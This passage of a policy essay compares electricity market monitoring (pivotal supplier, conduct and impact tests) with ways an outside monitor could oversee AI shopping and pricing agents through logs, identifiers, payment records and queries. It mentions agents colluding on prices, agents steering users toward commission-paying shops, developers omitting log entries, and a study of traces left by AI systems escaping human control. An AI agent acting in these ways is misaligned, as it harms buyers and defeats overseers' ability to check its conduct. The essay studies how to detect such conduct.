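Both sides had a point, but the case for immediate release is weaker when a monitor with no stake in the market already has the names and bids. The public version is more useful for checking the monitor's work later, though the missing names make even that difficult.

### Why the data is hard to avoid or fake

Because its access is permanent, a monitor can look at Northern's bids every day without telling Northern, even if it suspects nothing. But when New York's operator requests a company's records, it has to explain why it needs them, which could alert the company. Routine access is therefore better for finding problems, and requests are better for following up on them.

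It also helps a lot that the data comes from one place, the market operator. A monitor usually deals with one operator, and FERC deals with six for the daily market data. By contrast, nearly 3,600 companies report their own contracts and sales to FERC every quarter through a separate system, and FERC has to check whether each filed on time and run automated tests for errors. Northern also can't leave itself out of the operator's data unless it stops selling in the market.

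Every bidder in a market uses the operator's format, so a monitor can run the same test on all of them, but formats differ between markets. FERC originally proposed a common format for Order 760. New England's operator warned that it would take much longer to set up, and New York's state regulator expected the conversion to be costly. FERC let each operator keep its own format if it supplied a guide to the data and gave notice of changes. FERC's analysts now have to learn the peculiarities of more than 1,664 tables. They can manage this with six operators, but they couldn't if every seller had its own format.

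The most reliable data comes from settling trades, because money depends on it. Northern has to stand by its bid if the operator accepts it, and its metered output determines its pay. If the operator gets either one wrong, somebody loses money and has a reason to complain. Companies report their own cost figures and explanations for outages, and mistakes in these can last much longer. In another case that FERC closed in 2025, a municipal utility had recorded a generator's breakdowns as standby time for several years. The utility blamed poor training and calculated how much extra it had earned from promising capacity, and that money went to the market participants who had lost out. The investigation began with a referral from the market's monitor, which caught the error only after years of false reports.

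## What an outside monitor could see of AI agents

An electricity monitor can read Northern's bid but has to work out the reason for it from fuel bills and outage reports. An AI agent's records can show the reason more directly. If Hilltop told its pricing agent to follow every price increase by two rival shops, that instruction probably still exists as text on some company's computers. An agent monitor would need the right to read it and a way to connect it to records at other companies.

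### The records and who holds them

An agent works in a loop. It receives an instruction, its model writes text that may include a tool call, the tool returns a result, and the model continues from that result. Every step can leave a record. The table shows the records Maya's purchase might leave if her agent also asked Hilltop's sales agent for a discount.

| Record | Example | Main holder | Format |
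|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Maya's request and her $200 limit | Developer of her agent | Ordinary language |
| Model outputs | The agent's comparison of three offers | Developer of her agent | Ordinary language |
| Tool calls | Searches, page visits, the checkout | Developer; each shop has its own part | Structured, but varies by company |
| Messages between agents | The request for a discount and the reply | Developers on both sides | A shared protocol or a private format |
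| Payment | $184 to Hilltop | Card network, banks, marketplace | Standard card data |

How long these records last depends on who holds them. Payment records usually last for years, but prompts and outputs may not. In 2024 several AI companies were offering business customers services that kept no logs, although Google's version held them for 72 hours. The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but that category excludes most shopping agents. If an agent monitor needed a year of price data before it suspected collusion, the payment records would still exist, but the instructions behind the first price increases might be gone.

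*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists four ways for one agent to contact another: the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), MCP, custom connections for a particular industry, and the internal messages of the software framework the agents share. None has a central archive, so a record of a conversation exists only if one of the parties saves it.

### Identifying the agent

Researchers were studying how to monitor AI agents before agents were very useful. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, examined three measures: identifiers that show which agent took an action, activity logs that record what it did, and real-time monitoring that catches problems as they happen. It presented them as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

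An identifier could be a label showing that an AI agent made a purchase, or a number unique to that agent. The number could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's developer, user, tools and goals. If people complained about a scam involving the agent, a regulator could look up the number and ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

Parts of this now exist. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, which includes a specification for agent cards. Microsoft and the software company WSO2 sell services that give a company's agents identities and control what they can access. But *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. According to figures it cites, only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, and another 45.6 percent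 let agents share access keys, which work like passwords. If five agents use one key, the log of the system they access can't show which of them acted.

It is also unclear what an identifier should identify. For Maya's agent, it could be the model, which millions of other people also use; her own settings and tools; the running program, which may exist for only a few minutes; or her permission to spend up to $200. Otsuka and colleagues treat these as four kinds of identity and say that confusing them leads to the wrong solutions. The permission matters most to a market monitor because it leads to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. The standards for permissions are also the weakest. If Maya's agent hands the job to a second agent, which hands it to a third, no deployed standard lets a shop check the whole chain back to her.

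Payment companies have more reason than most to fix this because they have to settle disputes. In September 2026 Mastercard launched a virtual card for AI agents, with limits on spending and on which shops the agent may use. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard has also developed a record called Verifiable Intent, which shows who authorized the agent and what it was allowed to buy. With such a record, a card network could learn Maya's $200 limit, but not the two offers her agent turned down. When asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the user's instructions, Mastercard pointed to the record and didn't name anyone.

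These schemes are still changing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) now supports purchases made while the user is away, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). In April, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for signing in, announced that it would build common specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. In September, payment companies were still working on making their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Visa, which uses payment credentials to verify agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*), released a new version of its own wallet for agents in November.

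Many purchases may never carry such a record. Sataua cites a survey in which only 7 percent of American and British fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy under preset conditions without their approval. Meta's Muse can find a product and go through the checkout, but as of September it left the final approval to the user, so the payment could look exactly like one the user made alone.

### Activity logs

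Reid and colleagues list logging among the basic controls for systems of several agents. They want logs to record each agent's actions, messages to other agents and intermediate results, so that an investigator can reconstruct a failure. They also want each running copy of an agent to have its own identifier, because two copies of the same model may do different things. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires this kind of logging, but only from companies that want the certificate.

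OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes the records software produces about its own operation, has made the leading attempt at a common format. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for events such as the creation of an agent, though the project still labels it as in development. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by late August.

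The format is more useful to engineers than to investigators. It has fields for an agent's name, version and tool call details, but TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that it doesn't cover who authorized the agent or under what limits. Payment standards now being developed would record Maya's authorization but not the steps her agent took. A monitor would need both records and a shared number to link them.

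Cost also limits logging. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that storing and processing every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that other companies would hold some of the data anyway. They suggest logging more where the stakes are higher and borrowing sampling methods from cybersecurity, where companies may record only one in every thousand packets of network traffic.

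Sampling works well for measuring average prices but badly for connecting records. If the developers of Maya's agent and Hilltop's agent each keep a random one in a thousand transactions, they will both have a record of the same purchase only once in a million. To connect their records, the two developers would have to keep the same transactions, such as every purchase whose shared number ends in 000.

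### Real-time monitoring

Real-time monitoring can work without storing much data, just as a spam filter can block a message without keeping it. Chan and colleagues thought it best suited to clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. They also suggested that software could compare many agents and flag prices that move together as a possible sign of collusion.

Developers do some of this monitoring on their own systems. Anthropic checks its models' outputs for violations of its policies, which at first added 23 percent to the cost of running the models. The added cost fell to about 1 percent after Anthropic began running an inexpensive test on everything and a thorough one only on the small share that looked risky.

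That figure is encouraging, but checking one conversation for dangerous content is easier than checking whether three shops are colluding, which requires comparing agents that may come from three developers. Srikumar and Nguyen find no mature infrastructure even for monitoring agents inside large companies. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. People also have to review what the software flags. Cybersecurity analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, and 71 percent of those in security operations centers report burnout.

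### What EU law requires

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, though most of them don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026) divides these events into those that indicate a risk or major modification, those that help monitor the system after sale, and those that help monitor its operation. Article 72 requires the developer to have a plan for monitoring the system once customers are using it.

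The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Union's amending law delayed the logging rules to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A system on the market before its cut-off date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so an agent may not stay exempt for long.

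The starting date for monitoring after sale is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists this duty as applying since August 2, 2026 to AI in some regulated products, even though the main requirements for those products are delayed. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish its guidance and template for monitoring plans.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the Act for relying on pre-market assessments and on what developers choose to disclose. Lawmakers assumed that a system's risks would stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for an agent that plans its own steps and deals with strangers. A vending-machine agent that lost money at the Wall Street Journal worked much better at Anthropic's own offices, so a test at Anthropic would have missed the problem.

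The duties to keep logs and to monitor after sale partly address this criticism. But the companies keep the logs and do the monitoring, and regulators see the results only occasionally. FERC's rule gives an electricity monitor the operator's data before anyone suspects a problem.

The amending law does strengthen the Commission's AI Office, which now has sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse appear to fit that description. The Office can order a company to grant access to a system, explain it and retain data. It can also enter offices, copy records and appoint independent experts to help. Such an expert would be the closest thing in current law to an agent monitor with real powers. However, the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. If its expert found Hilltop's instruction to follow rivals'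 prices, the Office apparently couldn't use it to bring a price-fixing case.

### Protecting the people behind the agents

Northern's bids are trade secrets, and a leak would cost the company money. Maya's agent may have her email, her calendar and her bank login, so its records could reveal an illness or a debt. Chan and colleagues warn that when agents do most things for people, information about the agents becomes almost the same as information about their users. That information may even be easier to collect, because everything passes through one company. They recommend giving a monitor only the detail and records its task requires.

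How much access a monitor needs depends on what it suspects. It might suspect that the three shops' pricing agents are following each other's prices, or that Maya's agent steers her toward shops that pay its developer a commission. The table compares four ways of giving a monitor access.

| Method | What the monitor receives | Shops following each other | Agent steering its users |
|---|---|---|---|
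| Aggregation | Averages and totals | Prices rose together | Little, unless the totals cover rejected offers |
| Masking | Single records without names | Which shop moved first | Each cheaper offer the agent passed over |
| Queries run inside the company | Answers to its questions | Patterns among all sellers on that developer's system | How often paying shops won at a higher price |
| On-site inspection | Full records of a few cases | Hilltop's instruction to its agent | The developer's instruction to favor paying shops |

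Aggregation protects people well only in large groups. If one report covers 41 buyers in Maya's town and the next, after she closes her account, covers 40, the difference between the two totals is her spending. Differential privacy hides any one person's effect by adding a little random noise to the totals. The noise hardly matters in a total of 50,000 sales, but it could be larger than the real figures for a small shop like Hilltop.

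Masking identities is harder for agents than for power plants. An operator can delete Northern's name from a table of bids, but Maya might have told her agent that the grinder was for her brother's wedding in a particular town on a particular Saturday. Those details would be enough to identify her even with her name removed. A monitor could avoid most of this problem by taking only the structured parts of the record, such as prices, times and offers, while the developer keeps the conversation.

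Running queries inside the company looks like the best method for routine work. The monitor writes a query, the developer's computers run it on all users' data, and the monitor receives only the answer. Suppose the agent passed over a cheaper offer in 2 percent of purchases from ordinary shops and in 9 percent of those from shops that pay commission. The monitor would have found something suspicious without reading anyone's email. But the shops that pay commission might deliver faster, so the monitor would have to run more queries or inspect some cases in full.

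The monitor would also have to trust that the developer ran the query on complete data. It could test this by making a few purchases through the agent and checking that they appear in the results. A query also misses anything no one thought to ask about. On-site inspection can find such things, but it is slow, covers few cases and usually gives the company some warning.

Sellers need less protection than shoppers. Hilltop's pricing instructions are commercial information, much like Northern's bids, so a monitor could have routine access to them under similar confidentiality rules. Chan and colleagues mention a precedent in the CFTC, which collects identifying details from traders above a certain size. A similar threshold for AI agents would give a monitor most of the evidence about collusion without showing it individual shoppers' conversations. Evidence about steering comes mainly from the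 buyers' side. There, a monitor should be limited to queries and masked records unless it can show an independent adjudicator a strong reason for more access.

### What public traces show

An outside monitor can do some of its work without anyone's permission. Anyone can record the prices on the three shops' websites and notice that they rose in the same week. Stein's count of agents' tools also used only public data, and it showed roughly where people download them. About half of the downloads were in the United States, and one popular tool for financial trades had most of its users in Cyprus. Such counts can also give early warning. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar access into their own products. Public data like this is cheap to collect and helps a regulator decide where to look first.

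In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how much public traces can reveal about AI systems escaping human control, a different problem from unfair prices. They interviewed 14 experts in intelligence, security and AI safety, identified 12 kinds of trace, and rated each for feasibility and value. Conversations that users post online scored high on both. Unexpected connections between an AI system and outside computers scored high on value but low on feasibility, which they judged would become high if a regulator had access.

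They conclude that public traces can complement privileged access but cannot replace it, because many of the most revealing traces, such as companies' internal logs, are private. Outsiders also see less when people run agents on their own computers. Posted conversations are also limited because users post what strikes them as strange, so a market monitor relying on these posts would miss cases like Maya's, in which the user does not know whether she overpaid.

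Public traces are still valuable after a monitor gets private access, because the companies it monitors don't control them. If a developer's records showed steady prices while the shops' websites showed sharp increases, the monitor would know to question the records.

### How far the advantages of market data carry over

Market data is useful to electricity monitors because their access is permanent, the data comes from one place, every bidder uses the same format, and money depends on its accuracy. Agent records have none of these advantages today, and some would be harder to create than others.

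Giving a monitor permanent access is mostly a legal problem. The developer of a cloud-based agent already has the data, and a law could let the monitor run queries on it at any time without explaining why. The main drawbacks would be storage needs, longer retention and the danger of surveillance, so the law would have to restrict which queries could be run and who could run them. The monitor would still have no access to agents on people's own computers.

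No law can easily put the data in one place. The nearest substitute is a shared transaction number in the buyer's log, the seller's log and the payment record, so the three records can be matched. The payment standards could eventually supply one. But the joined record would be more intrusive than any of its parts, which is a reason to join records only for a specific inquiry.

A common format is closer, and a monitor may not need to wait for it. FERC already works with six operators that each use their own tables, and an agent monitor could start with a handful of large developers that each use their own format. Instructions are a harder problem, because a bid consists of numbers, while a prompt might ask for "something decent that isn't too expensive". A monitor can run the same test on every payment and most tool calls, but it will have to interpret instructions, probably using another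 AI model that also makes mistakes.

Accuracy is the hardest advantage to reproduce. Somebody complains when a card network records the wrong amount, but nobody loses money when a developer's log omits a prompt or a rejected offer, so the gap can last for years, as it did with the municipal utility's false outage records. A monitor could match payments against logs and investigate any agent purchase that has no log entry. This should be fairly inexpensive once payments and log entries carry the same reference number. It would expose a developer that hid whole purchases, but not one that deleted the cheaper offers its agent turned down, because those offers never produced a payment.

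## How market monitors detect market power and manipulation

A monitor that has Northern's bids and fuel bills still has to work out which bids are suspect. In 2025, New England's market software had about 1.9 million plant-hours of bids to check, according to ISO New England, too many for people to review one by one. Monitors therefore rely on screens, many of them automated. Some test whether a company could raise the price, while others test whether it bid as though it were trying to and whether the price moved as a result.

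### Structural tests

A structural test leaves bids out and measures how much the market needs a particular seller. The simplest one is the residual supply index:

Residual supply index = (total supply − the seller's supply) ÷ demand

If the result is below 1, the other sellers can't meet demand even by running everything they own. Economists call such a seller pivotal, and it could charge almost any price if no rule stopped it. In the first section's example, Northern owns 600 of the region's 1,300 MW, so its result is 0.74 when demand is 950 MW.

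PJM uses a stricter version, the three pivotal supplier test, which also removes the two largest sellers:

Three pivotal supplier score = (total supply − the two largest sellers' supply − the tested seller's supply) ÷ demand

For either of the two largest sellers, the calculation removes the three largest. A seller needs a score above 1 to pass.

Suppose demand is 1,000 MW and five sellers own 400, 300, 250, 200 and 150 MW, for a total of 1,300 MW.

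| Seller's size (MW) | Residual supply index | Three pivotal supplier score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 250 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 1.15 | 0.45 |

Without the 250 MW seller, the other four have 1,050 MW to meet demand of 1,000 MW, so its residual supply index is 1.05 and the market can meet demand without it. But this assumes that the other four sell everything they have. If the two largest also hold back, only 350 MW remains and the index drops to 0.35. The 250 MW seller has no power over the price by itself, but it has a great deal if its two largest rivals hold back too.

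They don't need a secret agreement. Each can see that supply is tight and bid high, expecting the others to do the same. The three pivotal supplier test therefore fails markets with few sellers even when buyers could do without any single seller. In this example even the smallest seller fails, and small newcomers would have to add more than 650 MW, half of the existing supply, before everyone passed. This strictness does limited harm if failing only means that a seller has to bid at cost, since a competitive seller would bid close to cost anyway.

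The results also depend on what counts as supply. New England's monitor checks for single pivotal sellers, counting backup reserves as part of demand. In 2025 it found at least one pivotal seller in 4.1 percent of hours in the day-ahead market but in 32.6 percent of five-minute intervals in the real-time market. Much of the gap comes from plants that take many hours to start. They can compete in the day-ahead market, but if they are off, they can't supply power within the next half hour.

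Ordinary measures of concentration can miss this kind of power. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators often use to judge mergers, adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives PJM's energy market an average score of 714, about the same as a market split equally among 14 companies. Regulators consider a market with that score unconcentrated. Yet three sellers were jointly pivotal in the day-ahead market on 348 days of the year, up from 181 in 2024.

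Both results can be right. If 14 equal companies share a market, removing three leaves about 79 percent of the supply, which is enough when demand is 60 percent of total supply but not when it is 85 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index ignores demand, so it would be the same on a mild night as on the hottest afternoon of the year. The monitor attributes the increase in 2025 to more days with peak demand above 130,000 MW.

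Local markets are often less competitive. When a power line reaches its limit, only plants in certain places can relieve the congestion. At six of PJM's ten most congested facilities in 2025, three or fewer companies on average could do so. If only three companies can, removing them leaves no supply, so the score is zero.

A structural test is less useful for choosing whom to investigate when nearly every seller fails it. In almost all of PJM's capacity auctions since 2007, sellers failed the three pivotal supplier test. In those auctions, the test is mainly a reason to limit bids at all times.

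### Conduct and impact tests

Being pivotal isn't an offense, and most pivotal sellers bid reasonably. Conduct and impact tests check whether a seller bid far above its costs and whether the bid affected the price.

The monitor first calculates a reference level from a plant's fuel and other running costs, from bids the operator accepted in recent competitive hours, or from past prices at the plant's location. Northern's gas plant costs $30 per MWh to run, so suppose its reference level is $30.

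The conduct test compares the bid with this reference level. Under NYISO's tariff, the general threshold is an increase of more than 300 percent or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower, and bids below $25 never fail. Areas cut off by congestion have separate rules. For Northern's plant, 300 percent of $30 is $90, which is less than $100, so a bid above $120 fails.

If a bid fails, the software reruns the auction with only that bid replaced by its reference level. The difference between the two prices is the bid's impact. Suppose the rules require action when a bid raises the price by more than 200 percent or $100, whichever is lower. The table uses the four plants from the first section, on the original day and on a hotter day when the region needs 1,200 MW.

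| Demand (MW) | Northern's gas bid | Price with this bid | Price with a $30 bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | $79 | $79 | $30 | Passes the conduct test |
| 1,200 | $150 | $150 | $80 | Fails the conduct test but passes the impact test |
| 1,200 | $250 | $250 | $80 | Fails both tests |

On the hotter day, the operator needs some output from all four plants. If the gas plant bids $250, the operator uses it last, and it sets the price at $250. In the rerun, the gas plant bids $30 and runs at full output, and the oil plant sets the price at $80. The $250 bid therefore raises the price by $170, so the software replaces that bid with $30.

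The other two rows show how much a seller can raise buyers' costs without having its bid changed. The $79 bid, which is the scheme from the first section, costs buyers an extra $46,550 in one hour, but it is well below the $120 threshold, so the software never calculates its impact. The $150 bid costs them $84,000 and also stands.

The impact test prevents pointless corrections. If a rival had enough power to spare at $81, Northern's $250 bid on the hotter day would raise the price by only $1, which would do buyers little harm.

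NYISO also tests the spread of prices within a bid, because a plant can bid different prices for different parts of its output. It subtracts the lowest price in the bid from the highest and compares the result with the same spread in the plant's reference levels, using the same 300 percent or $100 limit. For example, if a plant's reference levels run from $28 to $32 and its bid runs from $0 to $119, each price passes the ordinary test, since the limit for the most expensive part is $128. But the bid fails the spread test, because its spread is $119 and the limit is $16.

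PJM relies more on market structure. If a company fails the three pivotal supplier test in a local market, PJM should use the lower of the company's market bid and its cost-based offer. The cost-based offer is a second bid that the company prepares from its costs under PJM's rules. PJM has no 300 percent allowance. Northern's $79 bid would fail if congestion had created a local market around the plant, but not otherwise, because PJM has no such limit for the energy market as a whole.

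ISO New England's tariff combines the two approaches by providing for a structural test, a conduct test and an impact test. In 2025, about 132,000 of the 1.9 million plant-hours failed a structural test, and the software replaced bids in only 399 plant-hours.

### Screens for withholding

Conduct and impact tests mainly protect individual auctions. To find out whether withholding is widespread, monitors also estimate how much electricity was missing from the market.

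New England's monitor measures economic withholding by taking the output a plant could have produced at a cost no higher than the market price and subtracting the output its owner offered at or below that price. Suppose the price is $80 and Northern's 200 MW gas plant costs $30 to run. If Northern offers 150 MW at $30 and the last 50 MW at $95, it has withheld 50 MW. By this measure, sellers withheld an average of 1.3 percent of capacity in 2025. The measure leaves out slow-starting plants that were off, so a company could avoid it by offering such a plant at a price too high for it to be started.

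Physical withholding is harder to measure because there is no bid to examine. Monitors look for capacity that the owner didn't offer even though it would have made money at the market price. Northern's fake outage would show up as 150 MW of missing output that could have earned $50 per MWh, but a genuine breakdown would show up the same way.

The monitor can then check whether breakdowns cluster at times of tight supply and at companies whose other plants gain from a higher price, which would make them more suspicious. A company that owns only one gas plant loses money when it shuts down at a profitable price, while Northern earned an extra $20,000 on its coal plant. Because extreme weather breaks plants and raises prices at the same time, the monitor needs repair records and operating logs to settle individual cases.

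The rules also allow for genuine outages. NYISO, for example, doesn't treat a power line as withheld if it has failed or is out of service on an approved maintenance schedule. How well such an exception works depends on how well the monitor can check the reason given for the outage.

Sometimes a market's design makes the screen unnecessary. PJM's software automatically includes all available reserves in two of its backup markets, so sellers there cannot withhold them.

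### Trades that lose money on purpose

A company can also manipulate a market without owning a power plant. Traders can place virtual bids, which let them buy electricity a day ahead and sell it back in real time without using it. They can also buy financial transmission rights, which pay the price difference between two places on the grid.

Suppose a trader owns 500 MW of transmission rights that pay out when the day-ahead price in a city rises above the price at a wind farm. The trader makes virtual purchases of 50 MW in the city every hour, which raises the day-ahead price there by $2 per MWh. It loses $8 per MWh when it sells the power back, or $400 an hour, but its transmission rights pay an extra $1,000 an hour. The trader makes a net $600 an hour, even though the virtual purchases look like incompetent trading.

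A cross-product screen flags traders who repeatedly lose money on one product while holding a larger position that gains when those trades move the price. If the losing trades are virtual bids, the monitor can rerun the auction without them to estimate how far they moved the price. If the price hardly changes, the effect on the larger position couldn't have made up for the losses.

Even a strong result doesn't prove manipulation. Companies regularly hold one position that gains when another loses, to protect themselves from price changes. Monitoring Analytics notes that manipulation, unlike an exercise of market power, must be intentional, and that it can follow the letter of the rules. The monitor has to infer intent from market data, for instance by checking whether the losing trade would have made sense without the other position.

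Some trades make the motive easier to identify. A trader that buys and sells equal, offsetting amounts has nothing to gain from the price, so if it also collects a payment tied to its trading volume, that payment is the obvious motive.

High profits can also have innocent causes. In New England, the four largest holders of financial transmission rights owned 67 percent of them in 2025, and all holders together made $34 million after several years of losses or almost no profit. The monitor attributed the gain mainly to unexpected congestion from temporary work on power lines and didn't consider it a sign of market power.

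### Results from recent reports

Monitors found that energy markets were competitive in 2025, but their figures also show considerable market power at certain times and places. Markup is the percentage by which bids above cost raised the market price. A negative markup means that sellers on average bid below their estimated costs.

| Measure in 2025 | PJM | New England |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal sellers, day-ahead | Three jointly pivotal on 95.3% of days | At least one pivotal in 4.1% of hours |
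| Markup, day-ahead | 3.5% (April to December) | 2.7% |
| Markup, real-time | −0.3% | 5.9% |
| Share of plant-hours with replaced bids | About 2% day-ahead, 1.5% real-time | 0.02% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the two monitors define pivotal sellers and costs differently. Caplan (2020) complained about such differences on behalf of publicly owned utilities in *Measuring the Performance of Wholesale Electricity Markets*. She wanted all monitors to calculate markups the same way, without the extra allowances that some rules add to costs, and to report local price spikes as well as averages.

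PJM's results show how an annual average can hide high markups. The real-time markup was slightly negative over the year, but in peak hours in July it was $2.74 per MWh, or 3.5 percent of the price. At least one plant that set the price bid more than $900 above its cost-based offer. On 156 days, up from 88 in 2024, sellers that were jointly pivotal in the market as a whole set prices with markups above $100. Monitoring Analytics reached a favorable verdict because the plants that set prices generally bid close to cost, but it said some companies were withholding.

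In New England, the monitor ran the day-ahead auction twice in its own simulator, once with the actual bids and once with its estimates of costs in their place. Prices were 2.7 percent higher with the actual bids. The monitor also found no meaningful relationship between markups and how tight supply was, which is more telling because companies exploiting market power would be expected to raise their markups most when buyers had few alternatives.

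Similarly, energy prices in New York rose 35 to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, but Potomac Economics (2025) found that its measures of withheld capacity remained reasonably consistent with competition. In August 2026, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reported that PJM's energy market was also competitive in the first half of that year.

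### When the reference level is wrong

All the tests that involve costs depend on estimates. If a plant's reference level is too high, its owner can overcharge without failing a test, and the reported markup will be too low. If the reference level is too low, the software may force the plant to sell at a loss.

PJM's reference levels appear too high. Monitoring Analytics found that many companies bid less than their own cost-based offers, which suggests these offers include more than the cost of producing another MWh. PJM's rules let companies include some maintenance costs and a 10 percent margin. The monitor counts maintenance costs, the margin and markups as related to market power, and the three made up $6.35 of the 2025 average price of $50.73. So the near-zero markup in the table partly reflects generous rules about what counts as a cost.

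New England has a similar difficulty. Its monitor changed its method for estimating costs in 2022, and the new method gives lower markups for the same years. Where reference levels are based on past bids, a company could also raise its reference level by gradually raising its bids. The monitor has recommended relying more on costs.

Monitors generally respond to these problems by asking for better data on costs. New England's monitor supported a change to let reference levels reflect the higher price a plant may pay for gas when it needs more of it. FERC approved the change in November 2024. Monitoring Analytics reviews the fuel cost policy of every plant in PJM, and since 2016 it has asked PJM to require policies that anyone can check by following a fixed calculation. PJM hasn't adopted that recommendation.

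### When the threshold lets abuse through

Northern's $79 bid shows the drawback of a loose threshold. NYISO has one because, according to its tariff, it aims to correct only conduct that would substantially distort the market and to avoid interfering with competitive prices. A plant's true cost can change faster than its reference level, so with a very tight threshold the software would often override sellers who were right about their own costs. High prices in a real shortage are also useful because they encourage companies to build plants and customers to use less.

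New England's figures suggest that the threshold matters a lot. When the operator orders a particular plant to run to solve a short-term problem on the grid, the plant fails the conduct test if it bids more than 10 percent above its reference level. The software replaced bids in 210 of the 1,106 plant-hours of such orders in 2025. Under the general test for pivotal sellers, which has a looser threshold, it replaced bids in 206 plant-hours over five years, out of an average of more than 60,000 a year. The two groups differ, since a plant that expects such an order has an unusually good opportunity to overcharge. But the contrast is large enough that the low number of corrections under the general test is a poor measure of how many sellers bid above cost.

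New England's monitor points out that average markups in both markets were below even the 10 percent threshold, which suggests that competition is holding prices down where the tests don't. This is a reasonable reply for the market as a whole, but not for a single hour in which one seller bids far above cost. The monitor has repeatedly recommended reviewing the thresholds, so it evidently thinks they could be improved.

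Companies can also find ways around a test. In PJM, a company that fails the three pivotal supplier test may still get to use its market bid, because of how the software chooses between that bid and the cost-based offer. A market bid can be below cost for the first part of a plant's output and far above it for the rest. It can also have less flexible terms, such as a long minimum running time. In 2025, plants with local market power set the price with a markup in 9.4 percent of real-time intervals. Monitoring Analytics has recommended since 2015 that PJM always use the cost-based offer when a company fails the test, but PJM has not adopted the recommendation.

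Structural tests also have gaps. New England's monitor wants its test to take better account of companies with common owners. If the 250 MW and 200 MW sellers in the earlier example had the same parent, they would fail together, with a combined residual supply index of 0.85, although each passes separately. Current rules focus mainly on places where power can't get in, and the monitor also wants protection in places where it can't get out, such as an area with many wind farms and a full power line.

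### When an innocent seller fails

Some sellers fail a test because they are careless. In New England, three companies accounted for all 68 plant-hours in 2025 in which the software corrected grossly overstated start-up and related costs. The monitor says this may happen when a company doesn't update its bid after the price of gas changes. The software should correct the bid either way, because buyers shouldn't pay for the mistake, but the correction isn't evidence of a scheme.

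A test can also be too sensitive. After seeing unintended outcomes from the impact test in its new market for day-ahead reserves, ISO New England proposed a minimum threshold of $3 per MWh, so that bids that barely moved the price would no longer fail. The region's external monitor had recommended a similar change.

Profits are a particularly poor guide to market power. In *Pjm, Its Market Monitoring Unit, and the Hotline Tipster's Allegation*, Giberson discusses a tip that PJM received in September 2004 about a plant charging very high prices when the grid was under stress. An inquiry found that a lack of competition had let the plant earn an "excess" $20 million in two weeks. PJM's monitor wanted limits on that plant and on others without price caps. Giberson replies that, without more context, nobody could tell whether the profits came from market power or from normal operation. In a shortage,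 even a plant that bids at cost can make very large profits from the high market price.

The monitors' main answer is that a screen only starts an inquiry. Monitoring Analytics discusses a suspected violation with the company and analyzes more data before formally referring the matter to FERC. Automatic corrections don't allow time for these steps, which is a good reason to give them looser thresholds than a screen that only alerts an analyst.

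### What the methods require

All these methods work best with a standard product. The residual supply index, for example, can add up the output of nuclear, coal and gas plants because they all produce electricity. Location and time still matter, and defining a local market is mostly a matter of using the operator's model of the grid to find out which plants can relieve congestion on a particular power line.

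They also work only if someone can estimate the seller's cost. This is fairly easy for a gas plant, which burns a measurable amount of fuel with a published price. It is harder for a battery, whose main cost of selling now may be losing the chance to sell at a better price later. It is harder still for financial transmission rights, which have no production cost. New England's monitor says it is difficult to define even a competitive level of ownership for these rights, because companies buy them for different reasons, including speculation. The monitor therefore has to rely on ownership shares, profits and an explanation of what happened on the grid.

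Finally, impact tests require a market model that the monitor can rerun with one bid changed. Electricity auctions suit this unusually well because software sets the prices by fixed rules. But the rerun holds every other bid constant, and rivals might have bid differently if they had expected Northern to bid $30. The rerun also depends on the operator's software being correct. PJM's day-ahead software misidentified which bids were setting the price until a vendor fixed it in March 2025, so Monitoring Analytics couldn't calculate day-ahead markups for 2024 or the first three months of 2025.

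## Detecting harmful conduct by AI agents

A market monitor can treat Northern's $79 bid as suspicious because it has a good estimate of what the gas plant costs to run. No such figure exists for comparing coffee grinders, haggling over a discount or booking a trip, so a monitor of AI agents would need another benchmark. It could use a competitive price, the user's instructions, the agent's own past conduct, or a rerun of the same task with the same model.

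### A competitive price

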